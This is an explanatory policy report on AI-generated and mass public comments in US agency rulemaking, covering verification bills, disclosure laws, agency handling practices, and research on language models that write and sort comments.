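Checks may deter even commenters who are happy to give their names. Hickler says online comments have brought in people who find it hard to attend meetings because of caring responsibilities, shift work or disabilities. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club expects new safeguards to discourage participation and calls the result a "race to the bottom". Neither estimates how many people would drop out. The number would probably depend on the check, since a confirmation link takes a minute and an identity account may require a passport or driving licence.

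If an agency's identity checks deter the one engineer who has noticed a mistake in a proposal, the mistake may survive into the final rule. It therefore makes sense for agencies to check identities lightly when comments are submitted and more carefully when staff find a reason to be suspicious. The South Coast district is instead considering a system that would require human verification for every submission.

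### The federal bill on comment integrity

Congress has considered requiring such checks nationwide. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 7528 on March 5, 2024, and a House committee approved it two days later, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Technology and Public Commenting*. The full House passed it by voice vote in May, without opposition. Government Executive's *House bill targets AI-generated comments in rulemaking* (2024) reported that the bill was not meant to block AI-written comments.

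The House version of the U.S. Congress' *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* would have changed four things:

- Agencies would have had to verify "to the greatest extent possible", when a comment arrived, that a human being had submitted it.
- They would have had to decide, as far as practicable, whether each electronic comment belonged to a mass campaign, and to label it if it did.
- They could have posted one copy of a campaign's letter, or of one variation, with the number of matching submissions.
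- Each agency would have had a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments.

The bill stated that it should not discourage mass comments, which it described as "a vital part of the regulatory process".

Its main check required an agency to find out whether a human had submitted a comment, but not whether that human was the person named on it. A consultant who manually filed letters under other people's names would have passed, so the check did not address the problem in many of the known cases.

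The labelling rule might have worked better against letters reworded by AI. The bill defined mass comments as "identical, or substantively identical", which could cover 4,000 letters that make the same argument in different words. But staff would first have had to recognise the shared argument, then decide whether the letters came from one organiser or from people who happened to agree.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved a very different version by nine votes to none in November 2024 (*Committee Record*, 2024). The committee removed every new duty to verify, label or adopt policies. Instead, the White House budget office would have reported to Congress annually for five years on how common mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments were and what agencies did about them. The GAO would have written a separate report on computer-generated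 comments. The new text mentioned false attribution, which the House had left out, but provided no extra money. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on December 17 and died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Rep. Clay Higgins tried again in July 2026 with H.R. 9643. In a statement from his office, he argued that automated comments drown out real people and can create "a false sense of public opinion", a position close to the Brennan Center's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) kept the human check, the labels and the agency policies, but dropped the option to post a single sample copy.

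The House oversight committee approved the bill by 24 votes to 19. The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation. Higgins had said that he had changed the text to meet the Democrats' concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill", according to the committee's press release, *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The release gave only Republican arguments, so it does not explain why a proposal that had passed without opposition two years earlier now divided the parties.

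James Comer, the committee's chairman, said agencies had to manage "mostly identical computer-generated or mass comments". That description fits the campaigns of 2017 better than it fits letters varied by AI.

### Hidden direction behind real signers

An AI-varied letter passes a signature check if a real person has read it and agreed to send it. Kunst and colleagues argue that a campaign of such letters can still deceive people. They call it "cyborg propaganda" because it puts synthetic wording under real people's names.

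In one example, 5,000 people have installed a partisan campaigning app. The organiser sends them all one instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. Software then writes a different post for each user, based on their background and past writing, and the user approves it with a couple of taps. The software can also record how people respond and adjust the next instruction. Onlookers see thousands of posts in different styles and assume that many people have reached the same opinion independently.

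The argument that this deceives the onlookers has four steps:

1. Each poster is real and has consented, so nobody has lied about who is speaking.
2. People increasingly use AI to draft what they write, so borrowed wording alone is not the main wrong.
3. An onlooker gives weight to many similar posts because they seem to come from independent people.
4. The organiser hides the central direction, so the onlooker is wrong about how independent the posts are and where they came from.

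Renee Loth made a similar complaint about form letters at The Boston Globe. Kunst and colleagues extend it to letters that do not match.

An official who uses the comments in a docket to judge how strongly the public feels can make the same mistake as the onlooker. An official who reads them only for facts, such as a drainage figure, is misled less, but might still want to know if a gas company paid for the figure, since that would be a reason to check it.

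The paper is conceptual and does not measure any campaign's effect. As evidence of what the tools are meant to do, it cites companies' advertising, such as the claim by Greenfly, a US platform, that it can "synchronize an army of advocates". Its strongest support is investigative reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes distinct comments for users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. It argues for regulation on the basis of the risk, not proof that these campaigns change minds.

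### When organised speech is fair

Kunst and colleagues also give arguments in favour of coordination and the use of AI. Paid advertising and influencers already drown out ordinary people online, so local activists who oppose a company may get nowhere unless they pool their influence, much as workers do in a union. AI can also help people who hold an opinion but cannot express it persuasively, and a user who changes the draft becomes its co-author. This is close to Mendelson's defence of borrowed wording.

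They accept this defence only if four conditions hold together:

- **Access:** poorly funded groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
- **Openness to participants:** users can see who wrote the instruction, who paid for it and what it is for before they approve a post.
- **Room to edit:** users can substantially change the text.
- **Accountability:** the public can identify whoever runs the platform, who must disclose as much as other political organisations that spend similar sums.

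The birdwatching club would do well on most of these. Its members know the club and what it wants, they could rewrite their letters, and a cheap chatbot could produce the drafts. The Southern California campaign looks weaker, because its consultant did not answer when a newspaper asked who had paid for it. It is unclear whether the people who did agree to send messages knew more than the public.

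The paper concludes that commercial platforms systematically fail all four conditions, which is a strong claim to rest largely on advertising and a few investigations. Some platforms may let users rewrite their messages freely, and a small charity may be able to afford to use one. The conditions are more useful for assessing a particular campaign than for judging the whole industry.

### Asking about affiliation

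Some newspaper editors ask letter writers whether they have a connection to the subject they are writing about, as Thomas Feyer did at The New York Times. The question works well when the signer is the interested party, as Michael Saltsman was in his letters against higher minimum wages. An editor could refuse such a letter or tell readers who employed the writer.

Asking signers about their interests works less well when an organiser recruits people with no stake of their own. The older people named on the Medicare Advantage letters, for example, could truthfully have told an editor that they did not work for an insurer.

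An agency could ask on its comment form whether an organisation suggested or drafted the text. Many members of the birdwatching club would presumably say yes. But a signer may not know who is paying, particularly if the money passed through several contractors. Only the organiser can reliably answer that, so Kunst and colleagues want the legal duty to fall on organisers instead of signers.

Their main proposal is to make the platforms register as political action committees, the US organisations that raise and spend money on elections and must disclose their finances, or as something equivalent. A platform would have to register if it met all three parts of a test:

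1. It writes, substantially drafts or selects what users post.
2. It coordinates users under a central instruction about timing and targets.
3. A political actor pays it to do so.

The club would not have to register, since nobody pays it to run the campaign. A firm hired by a trade association to produce AI-varied letters would probably have to register if the regulator counted the association as a political actor. A platform that only helped volunteers share their own writing would not meet the first part of the test.

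The proposal needs changes to cover rulemaking, because a comment campaign on a rule, such as one about water heaters, does not support a candidate. Lobbying law would be a more natural basis than election law. But the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count a written comment filed in a public proceeding as a lobbying contact, so comment campaigns alone do not trigger registration.

The other remedies transfer unevenly:

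| Proposal for social media | Equivalent in a docket |
|---|---|
| Give researchers data on timing and on links between accounts | Release filing times and sending addresses under privacy safeguards |
| Penalise platforms whose algorithms promote coordinated posts without checking for coordination | None, because a docket does not promote comments |
| Limit how fast users can approve machine-written posts | Add a pause or review step before submission |
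| Let users label coordinated campaigns | Let the public flag suspected campaigns for staff to check |

The first would help outsiders most. Researchers can already read most federal comments, but they can learn little from the text about a campaign that varies its wording. A pause before submission would barely trouble the birdwatchers, who each send one letter, but the authors warn that such delays can burden people who need AI to write. Organisers could also abuse public flags by marking their opponents' sincere comments as fake.

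### California's disclosure laws

In 2018, California passed a law that bars people from using a bot to mislead others about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. The law took effect in July 2019. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in *AB 410* (2025) that anyone who discloses the bot is not liable.

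The law does not cover most comment campaigns, for two reasons. It applies only to sales and attempts to win votes in an election, and a comment on a proposed rule is neither. It also defines a bot as an automated account, according to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025), so it would not cover a birdwatcher who read a machine-written letter and sent it herself. AB 410 would have broadened the law, but the bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

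Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires large AI developers to embed hidden, machine-readable marks in content their systems generate. A 2025 addition will make large online platforms show users this information from early 2027. According to the committee's analysis, these duties cover images, audio and video, so they seem to offer little help with written comments.

The state now has a law specifically on public comments. Christopher Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0 and became law on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The final text keeps the rule that AI systems are not "persons" entitled to take part. The committee's staff had doubted that the rule would change much, since no agency was treating AI systems as people.

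Two other provisions matter more. The first protects a person who uses AI for her own dealings with government, as long as their volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". For example, a British service called Objector scans planning applications and writes objections to them. A resident who used it to oppose one building near her home would be protected, but someone who used it to object to every application in the state might not be. The limit applies to each person, so it would not restrict a campaign in which 4,000 people each sent one letter.

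The second provision forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a real person has submitted something to a government agency. This would cover a consultant who has a language model write letters from invented supporters, but apparently not one who pastes the same paragraph 4,000 times under stolen names without AI. Other laws on fraud or impersonation might cover the second case. The word "knowingly" may also protect a sponsor who leaves the work to contractors and asks few questions, as the broadband companies did in 2017.

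SB 1159 also lets agencies use the detection tools that developers must provide under the AI Transparency Act. If those tools cover only images, audio and video, they could help expose a fake speaker at an online hearing but not a fake letter. The new law does not require a campaign's organiser to say who is paying.

### Free-speech limits on naming organisers

A law requiring this would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Kunst and colleagues think US law rules out most limits on the content of AI-assisted posts, and that a requirement to register platforms and their funders has the best chance of being upheld in court. They expect little from the deadlocked Federal Election Commission and more from the states.

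The Supreme Court's decisions support part of this. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court upheld a law that made paid lobbyists register, and interpreted it as covering pressure on Congress through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in the case of a woman who had leafleted against a school tax. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it rejected California's demand that charities disclose their major donors to the state, because the state had collected far more information than it needed.

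A narrow rule requiring paid firms to name their clients when they organise comments would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring every group to disclose its members or donors. It could cover the consultant and his developer without covering the birdwatching club. But a sponsor might then fund a friendly non-profit to run the campaign with its own staff. A rule requiring the non-profit to name that sponsor would be closer to the donor list that the Court rejected.

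## Counting a campaign once and answering what remains

An agency that knows who organised a campaign still has to deal with the letters. A newspaper editor can print one of them, or none, and do nothing more, but agency staff have to decide how many to publish and look for points that need an answer. They can do both quickly when the letters match.

### One letter posted, every copy counted

EPA has posting rules for what it calls mass mail campaigns. When staff judge that submissions are duplicates or near-duplicates from one campaign, they post one sample on Regulations.gov with the total number of letters. If the organiser delivers the letters in one bundle, staff generally post the whole bundle with its total, even if that means scanning handwritten letters.

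EPA posted nearly 120,000 fewer comments than it received on its proposal about federally protected waters. If the 47 campaign records that Marcum and Haddad found account for the whole gap, each represents about 2,500 letters on average. In contrast, a Forest Service docket that closed three days earlier showed 19,826 comments both received and posted, either because it attracted few form letters or because the Forest Service posts every copy.

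EPA's practice resembles that of the editors who printed one letter with a list of everyone who had sent it, except that EPA gives the number of senders instead of their names. The omission could matter to someone whose name a contractor used without permission. She might find a posted comment by searching the website, but not a copy that EPA counted and did not post.

Another risk is that staff who read only a sample of near-duplicate letters will miss a new fact in one of the others. For example, a birdwatcher might add to her club's letter a sentence about how high the water rises behind her house, but leave most of the wording unchanged. In 2021, ACUS said agencies could post either a single example or "only non-identical content", according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. The second option would pick out her sentence.

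### What happens when nothing matches

Counting a campaign once saves a lot of work when most of a docket consists of copies. In the 2017 net neutrality docket, only about 6 percent of the comments were unique, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*. People or programs had submitted the other texts more than once, some of them hundreds of thousands of times.

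Software that compares wording would find few or no duplicates in a campaign of 20,000 letters varied by AI. With so little to hold back, EPA's staff would presumably post all or nearly all of them. Visitors to the docket would also lose the record of the campaign and its size.

A newspaper could protect itself by limiting how often each person may write, as the Deseret News does by allowing one letter every 30 days. Such a limit fits badly with a statute that lets "interested persons" submit their views. An engineer might comment on one mistake in a proposal and notice another a week later, and the agency would want to know about both. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that individuals' comments can supply on-the-ground data and experience. An agency that accepts anonymous comments would also struggle to tell who had already reached the limit.

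Limiting the number of comments per person would do little against campaigns in a docket, just as such limits did little at newspapers, because each signer sends only one letter. The limit would mainly affect an enthusiast who sends the same comment 50 times, and staff can already handle those comments by answering his argument once.

Regulations.gov instead limits how quickly comments can be submitted. As Brookings described the system in 2023, the web form used a test meant to keep out programs, and organisations needed an access key to submit comments automatically. Each key allowed up to 50 comments a minute and 500 an hour, and the General Services Administration could revoke it for abuse. At 500 an hour, an organiser would need 40 hours to file 20,000 letters. The limit protects the website from collapse but doesn't reduce the number of letters staff receive.

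### Reading 20,000 letters

A rough calculation shows how much work the variation adds. Take two campaigns of 20,000 letters, one identical and one varied by AI, and assume that:

- reading a letter and noting its points takes two minutes
- software groups the identical letters, and staff read one of them plus 200 others to check the grouping
- staff read every varied letter
- the identical letter makes one factual claim that needs checking, while one in 100 varied letters makes such a claim that appears in no other letter
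- checking a claim takes 30 minutes.

| | Identical letters | Varied letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters read | 201 | 20,000 |
| Reading time | 6.7 hours | 667 hours |
| Claims to check | 1 | 200 |
| Checking time | 0.5 hours | 100 hours |
| **Total** | **7.2 hours** | **767 hours** |

The varied letters take about a hundred times as long. One person working 40 hours a week would need 19 weeks, and a team of ten would need about two. A large agency could probably manage that, though it would be a nuisance. At two minutes each, the comments in the IRS's digital asset docket would have taken about 1,500 hours to read, and officials there said they had enough staff.

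The total depends heavily on how many claims the letters contain. If one varied letter in ten made a claim of its own, checking would take 1,000 hours, longer than reading the letters. An organiser could also tell a language model to put a different statistic, true or false, in every letter. Checking 20,000 statistics would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. Staff could set many of these claims aside as irrelevant, but only after reading them.

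Staff could save time by sampling. Suppose software sorts 19,000 of the varied letters into 12 groups of about equal size, each making broadly the same argument, and leaves 1,000 that fit no group. If staff read 50 letters from each group and all of the leftovers, they read 1,600 letters in about 53 hours. But each grouped letter has only about a 3 percent chance of being read. If one of those letters contains the objection a court later asks about, the agency will probably miss it. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court paused a rule over an objection raised in a few comments. To reduce this risk, the software has to find the separate points in every letter as well as its main theme.

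### Software that sorts by argument

Subject experts in agencies already rely on others to sort public comments. *Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing*, which describes a project at the federal health department, explains that staff or contractors first process the comments, sometimes thousands of them. The experts then search the sorted comments for those that concern their part of the rule. The department found this costly and inefficient, and the method varied from office to office. The federal CDO Council (2021), made up of agencies' chief data officers, ran a pilot that used language software to speed up this work.

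Brookings suggested in 2023 that language models could take this further by summarising comments, sorting them into categories that staff had chosen and grouping those with similar content. Staff could then outline a response to each group and have the model write it in the style of the Federal Register.

Agencies have since begun to use such tools. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, count at least seven federal agencies that report using AI to help analyse comments. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report from August, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Zank, in *The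 IRS may turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments*, reports that the IRS, which has no policy on AI-written comments, is considering a tool of its own, and that its lawyers are checking whether one would meet the legal requirements for reviewing comments.

Classifying comments as for or against is probably the easiest of these tasks, and the least useful for writing a rule. It produces a tally, which an agency may not use to decide the outcome. Staff who have to answer significant comments need to know the commenters' reasons.

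### Matching claims to provisions

Spangher and colleagues built a sorting process of the kind an agency would need, and tried it on a very large collection. DOCKET, their dataset, holds 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. The Federal Communications Commission alone received 30.6 million of the comments. The process works roughly like this:

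1. Software groups comments that share much of their wording and takes one comment to represent each group.
2. A language model lists the separate claims in that comment. It found 13.6 million claims in all.
3. Other software looks for the provision of the proposed rule that each claim addresses, and for any reply in the final rule.
4. A second language model checks the matches that the software rated as plausible.

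The first step repeats EPA's method, which would treat AI-varied letters as separate comments. The third step could still group them, because it attaches letters that make the same claim about the same provision to that provision, however they are worded. An official could then see that 4,000 letters object to one drainage limit and that a single letter questions the map.

The researchers tested the matching on the 2017 net neutrality docket, where the commission had, unusually, cited individual comments in its replies. One of the researchers, Cassandra Handan-Nader, had earlier used those citations to trace about 1,200 links between comments and replies, and the matching recovered 88 percent of them. The researchers think some of the missed links were weak to begin with, but an agency that relied on the matching alone might overlook a comment it had to answer.

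Results also varied between agencies. The matching software in the third step scored 0.69 on a scale that combines missed and mistaken matches, where 1 is perfect. For four agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, it scored between 0.73 and 0.81. For six others, including the Food and Drug Administration, it scored below 0.1. Those low scores are imprecise because the researchers had at most 25 true matches for each of the six agencies. Still, an official could not assume that a tool tested on aviation rules would work on rules about food labels. The process also failed to extract usable text from about 29 percent of the comments, often because a record was unreachable or a file unreadable. An agency would still have to open those comments.

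The dataset gives some reason to think individuals' comments are worth this trouble. A language model classified about 30 percent of all comments, and nearly one in ten from individuals, as having technical content, such as a reference to a statute or a particular provision. The share of comment groups that received a reply ranged from 27 to 87 percent across agencies. When a comment matched a provision that the agency later modified, the final text included the comment's wording 10.8 percent of the time, and for newly added provisions the figure was 26 percent. These last two figures are high partly because they cover only comments that the software had matched to a changed provision. An agency may also have received the same suggestion from elsewhere.

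### What models write when asked to comment

The researchers also used the dataset to build DOCKETBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models raise the same points as people. It covers 558 dockets, with 22,837 proposed provisions and 13,824 comments. The researchers gave each proposal to five models (GPT-5, two smaller OpenAI models and two of Meta's Llama models), asked how the rule should change, and compared the answers with what people had written. GPT-5, the newest of the five, came out in 2025, so the best models of late 2026 might do better.

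The models wrote like human commenters but made mostly different points. Between 65 and 80 percent of their stylistic features also appeared in human comments on the same docket, but only 18 to 30 percent of their claims matched one that a person had made. The models also spread their comments across more provisions, addressing 78 to 99 percent of those in a typical docket, while people addressed 46 percent.

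GPT-5 mini's claims differed from people's in kind:

| Share of claims that | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

When a model and a person commented on the same subject, the researchers recorded whether they agreed. Most models agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labour unions. The larger Llama model agreed with 47 percent of government claims and 26 percent of union claims. GPT-5 was more even, agreeing with 68 percent of industry claims and 61 percent of union claims. The unions' positions are also unpopular with other human commenters, which explains part of the gap.

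Telling a model to write as a union representative changed its stance more than its arguments. Three-quarters of the claims real unions made were about safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' claims. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments in other dockets helped more, raising its share of matching claims from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. The researchers suggest that the models lacked information about what such groups want, and that the formal language of a proposed rule makes a model write more like lawyers and officials.

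An organiser who lets a model choose the arguments may produce letters full of points that no human commenter has made, which staff would have to read and assess. IRS officials described an easier case, in which AI letters made the same point in different words. The results also suggest that a campaign whose model had only the text of the proposal might be recognisable from its even, procedural coverage of the rule, at least until the organiser gave the model members' own stories.

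The benchmark is less informative about software that reads comments, because the researchers tested what models write. They worry that a model that favours procedural arguments would find them in whatever it summarised, and so give the agency "what the median lawyer would have said". That is plausible but unproven. A direct test would give a model the same argument twice, once in a lawyer's prose and once in a warehouse worker's words, and check whether the model recorded it both times. An agency could run this test cheaply on comments from its old dockets before buying a tool.

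### When software reads for the agency

Former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules if agencies had used AI in making them. The argument goes like this:

1. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the relevant material in the comments and to reach its decision by reasoning.
2. If software leaves a point out of its summary, no official may ever consider that point.
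3. It is generally not possible to understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions, according to Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida.
4. An agency that a court asks about the missing point may therefore be unable to explain why it went unanswered.

Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a similar concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

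The usual reply is that officials still make the decision. Brookings thought language models were most useful when combined with expertise, because experts can check and add to what a model produces. The argument against sorting comments with a model also seems to apply to sorting them by hand, since a tired contractor can overlook a point and nobody can inspect his reasoning. Courts have traditionally looked at whether the agency answered the significant comments and gave sound reasons, and an agency that does both has a good defence however it sorted the comments.

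This reply is strongest for mistakes that are visible in the summary itself. An expert will notice a false statement about wetlands, but she would have to look at the comments to notice that the summary omits an objection. Staff could compare a random sample of letters with the software's account of them. As with the checks on signers, a sample of 299 would very probably include at least one error if the software misreported 1 percent of the letters, and reading it would take about ten hours at two minutes a letter. A sample would probably still miss a single overlooked letter among 20,000. To guard against that, staff could have the software flag every letter that makes a point found in no other letter, and then read those letters in full.

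Brookings also asked who should do the "thinking work" of government, which checking does not settle. Scholars had already asked whether agencies should let contractors draft rules, since some tasks may be "inherently governmental". Using a model to group letters by topic is some way from handing over such a task. Using it to decide which objections are significant comes much closer, because the law leaves that judgment to the agency.

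### The Administrative Conference's advice

ACUS began looking at mass and fake comments at a forum in 2018. It adopted a recommendation on them in 2021 but did not settle what such comments are worth. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), an essay by the ACUS attorney Danielle Schulkin, reports that some participants thought mass comments could help an agency predict how well people would comply with a rule. Some thought even comments written by bots could be useful, because bots might find typos, broken links and wrong legal citations in a proposal.

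The recommendation therefore concentrates on handling the comments. Besides the advice on posting, it tells agencies to:

- consider tests that keep out bots, and software that finds duplicates
- let people whose names someone else has used ask for the comment to be anonymised or removed
- tell the public how they post and use mass comments, and which kinds of comment would help them most
- welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of many identical ones.

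The last item would suit the birdwatching club. The club could file one letter with 4,000 names, the agency would read it once and count every signer, and nobody would need a language model to vary the wording. Members with more to add could still write separately. But an organiser would have no reason to file a joint letter if they wanted officials to believe that thousands of people had the same thought independently.

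The advice on duplicates is less useful now, because it dates from before ChatGPT and works best on letters that match. ACUS is returning to the subject, and in April 2026 it advertised for consultants to study how agencies receive, share, analyse and respond to comments, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). The study will cover the use of contractors and how agencies buy and use AI tools. The consultants' fees are capped at $25,000 in total, a small sum for a survey of practice across the federal government.

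On October 26, ACUS asked the public for comments on the same subject. The deadline is December 28, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* (2026). Marcum and Paine published their figures on docket sizes partly to help people respond, and built a public dashboard that shows when a docket is unusually large. They also want better data on rulemaking dockets, which would help outsiders check what agencies do with the comments they receive.

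The consultants are due to take part in a meeting of the full conference in December 2027 or June 2028, so a new recommendation is unlikely before then. By that time the CDC will have been using AI to sort comments for well over a year.
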